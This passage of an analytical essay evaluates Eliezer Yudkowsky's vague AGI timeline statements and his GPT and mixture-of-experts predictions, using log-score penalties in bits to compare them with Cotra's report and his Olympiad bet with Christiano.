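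Christiano had also said that losing might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Yudkowsky, who won, had published no figure for 2040, so readers could not tell how the result should change his timeline.

### A claim about GPT that nobody has tested

In the same essay in which he refuses to name a year, Yudkowsky makes a technical claim about the limits of GPT-3's design. He "mostly" suspected that if developers scaled the exact GPT architecture up to the size that Open Philanthropy considered equivalent to a human brain, and trained it with the techniques of 2021, the result would improve only a little on GPT-3. It would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better", he wrote, more than a year before GPT-4 came out.

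No company has announced such an experiment. The essay puts the brain-sized model at 300 trillion parameters, well over a thousand times as many as GPT-3 had. AI has since gone far beyond GPT-4, but developers also changed how they train their models. For instance, they now reward models for solving problems and let them reason at length before answering. For scoring purposes, a defender can correctly say that the conditions never held.

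However, Yudkowsky also used the claim to deny that Cotra's report gave even a latest plausible date. Later systems came from modifying the method she assumed, and he counts modifications of that kind as "very much within the deep learning paradigm". His prediction about the unmodified design could still be true, but it now gives much less reason to doubt that some version of deep learning will reach AGI.

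He also doubted that mixture-of-experts, a technique that splits a model into parts and uses only some of them for each input, would succeed. It has since become a common way to build large models, including DeepSeek's V3. He had called this only his main expectation, so the error counts little against him. But he added that if he had thought the technique promising, he would not have drawn attention to it, because he didn't want to bring AGI closer. His published technical opinions are therefore a filtered sample, and he may have made correct predictions in private that nobody can credit him for.

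The essay also contains two conditional dates. He writes that if deep learning is still the leading method when the world ends, that will be because the world ended before 2030. If it ends through a method as inefficient as the one used today to train neural networks, it probably ended "before say 2040(???)". The question marks show that he puts little weight on the year, but both remarks are easier to prove wrong than anything he says about his median. The first will be wrong if people use deep learning to build AGI in 2034 and deep learning is still the best method available.

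### What "well before 2050" commits him to

Yudkowsky's main statement about timing is his admission that his behaviour implies a median "well before 2050". This would fit a hypothetical forecaster whose median is 2030 and another whose median is 2040, even though the first gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and the second gives it 15%.

| If no AGI by the end of | Early forecaster had given | Her penalty | Late forecaster had given | His penalty |
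|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 1 bit | 15% | 0.23 bits |
| 2035 | 70% | 1.7 bits | 33% | 0.6 bits |
| 2040 | 80% | 2.3 bits | 50% | 1 bit |

If 2030 ends without AGI, a critic can't fairly penalize Yudkowsky one bit, because he never said that he was the early forecaster. Even 0.23 bits could be too much, because someone who gave AGI no chance before 2038 and a 50% chance by 2040 would also fit his words. The only fair penalty is the smallest that any distribution matching his words would incur, and that is zero for many years. One sympathetic reader took the phrase to mean a median of 2045 at the latest, and more likely 2040. On that reading, a critic would have to wait until the end of 2045, 24 years after he made the statement, to penalize him a full bit.

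The same vagueness limits Yudkowsky's credit if he turns out to be right. Suppose AGI arrives by the end of 2030, which Cotra's report gave about a 10% chance. The early forecaster gave it five times that probability and so scores 2.3 bits better than the report, while the late forecaster gave it one and a half times that probability and scores 0.6 bits better. Supporters who then say that Yudkowsky was spectacularly right will be assuming the early forecaster's distribution, which he did not supply.

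Yudkowsky deserves some credit for the direction. In 2021 he said that Open Philanthropy's dates were too late, shortly before Alexander's adjustments to the model moved its median later, to 2065, and the evidence since then has favoured him. But someone tossing a coin would have called the direction correctly half the time, so a correct call can make Yudkowsky at most twice as credible as the coin-tosser, which is one bit of evidence. He gained the same amount over Christiano by saying "at least 16%", and that question was settled within four years.

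### Criticising forecasts without making one

Some people think Yudkowsky's criticism of Cotra's report was unfair, whatever the merits of his argument. One commenter told him it was bad manners to criticise others for making clear predictions when he had made none publicly himself. A defender replied by quoting his remark about a median well before 2050. The defender argued that people could fault Yudkowsky for being vague but not for making no prediction, because he was plainly on record as saying the report's dates were too late.

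Another commenter accepted this reading and used it against Yudkowsky. If his median was 2040, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then, while the report gave it about 25%. The commenter considered that gap "approximately nothing" among AI forecasts. Yet Yudkowsky has since called a 2050 median "nuts in retrospect", without mentioning how wide the report's distribution was or that his own implied median might look almost as bad.

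If AGI arrives by 2040, a forecaster who said 50% outscores one who said 25% by one bit, and if it doesn't, he scores about 0.6 bits worse. A gap this small justifies calling the report's date too late, but hardly "nuts". The stronger language might be fair if Yudkowsky's private distribution was much earlier than this, but then he is asking readers to compare the report's published number with one he hasn't published.

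The charge of bad manners fails against most of what Yudkowsky wrote, because a critic can show that a calculation is irrelevant without giving a date. Someone can explain why the brain's 20-watt power use is no guide to when AGI will arrive without having any idea when it will. The charge is stronger against his claim that the dates in Cotra's report were too late. That claim is itself a forecast, and Yudkowsky didn't say how much too late they were, so nobody can check it as closely as Alexander and Crox later checked Cotra's.

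The Olympiad bet suggests that he could have included it without much difficulty. He offered 16% in passing, called it a minimum, and said he hadn't thought about it enough. He worries that rough spoken numbers like this will be stupider than his intuitions, but this one has earned him the clearest credit in his record.
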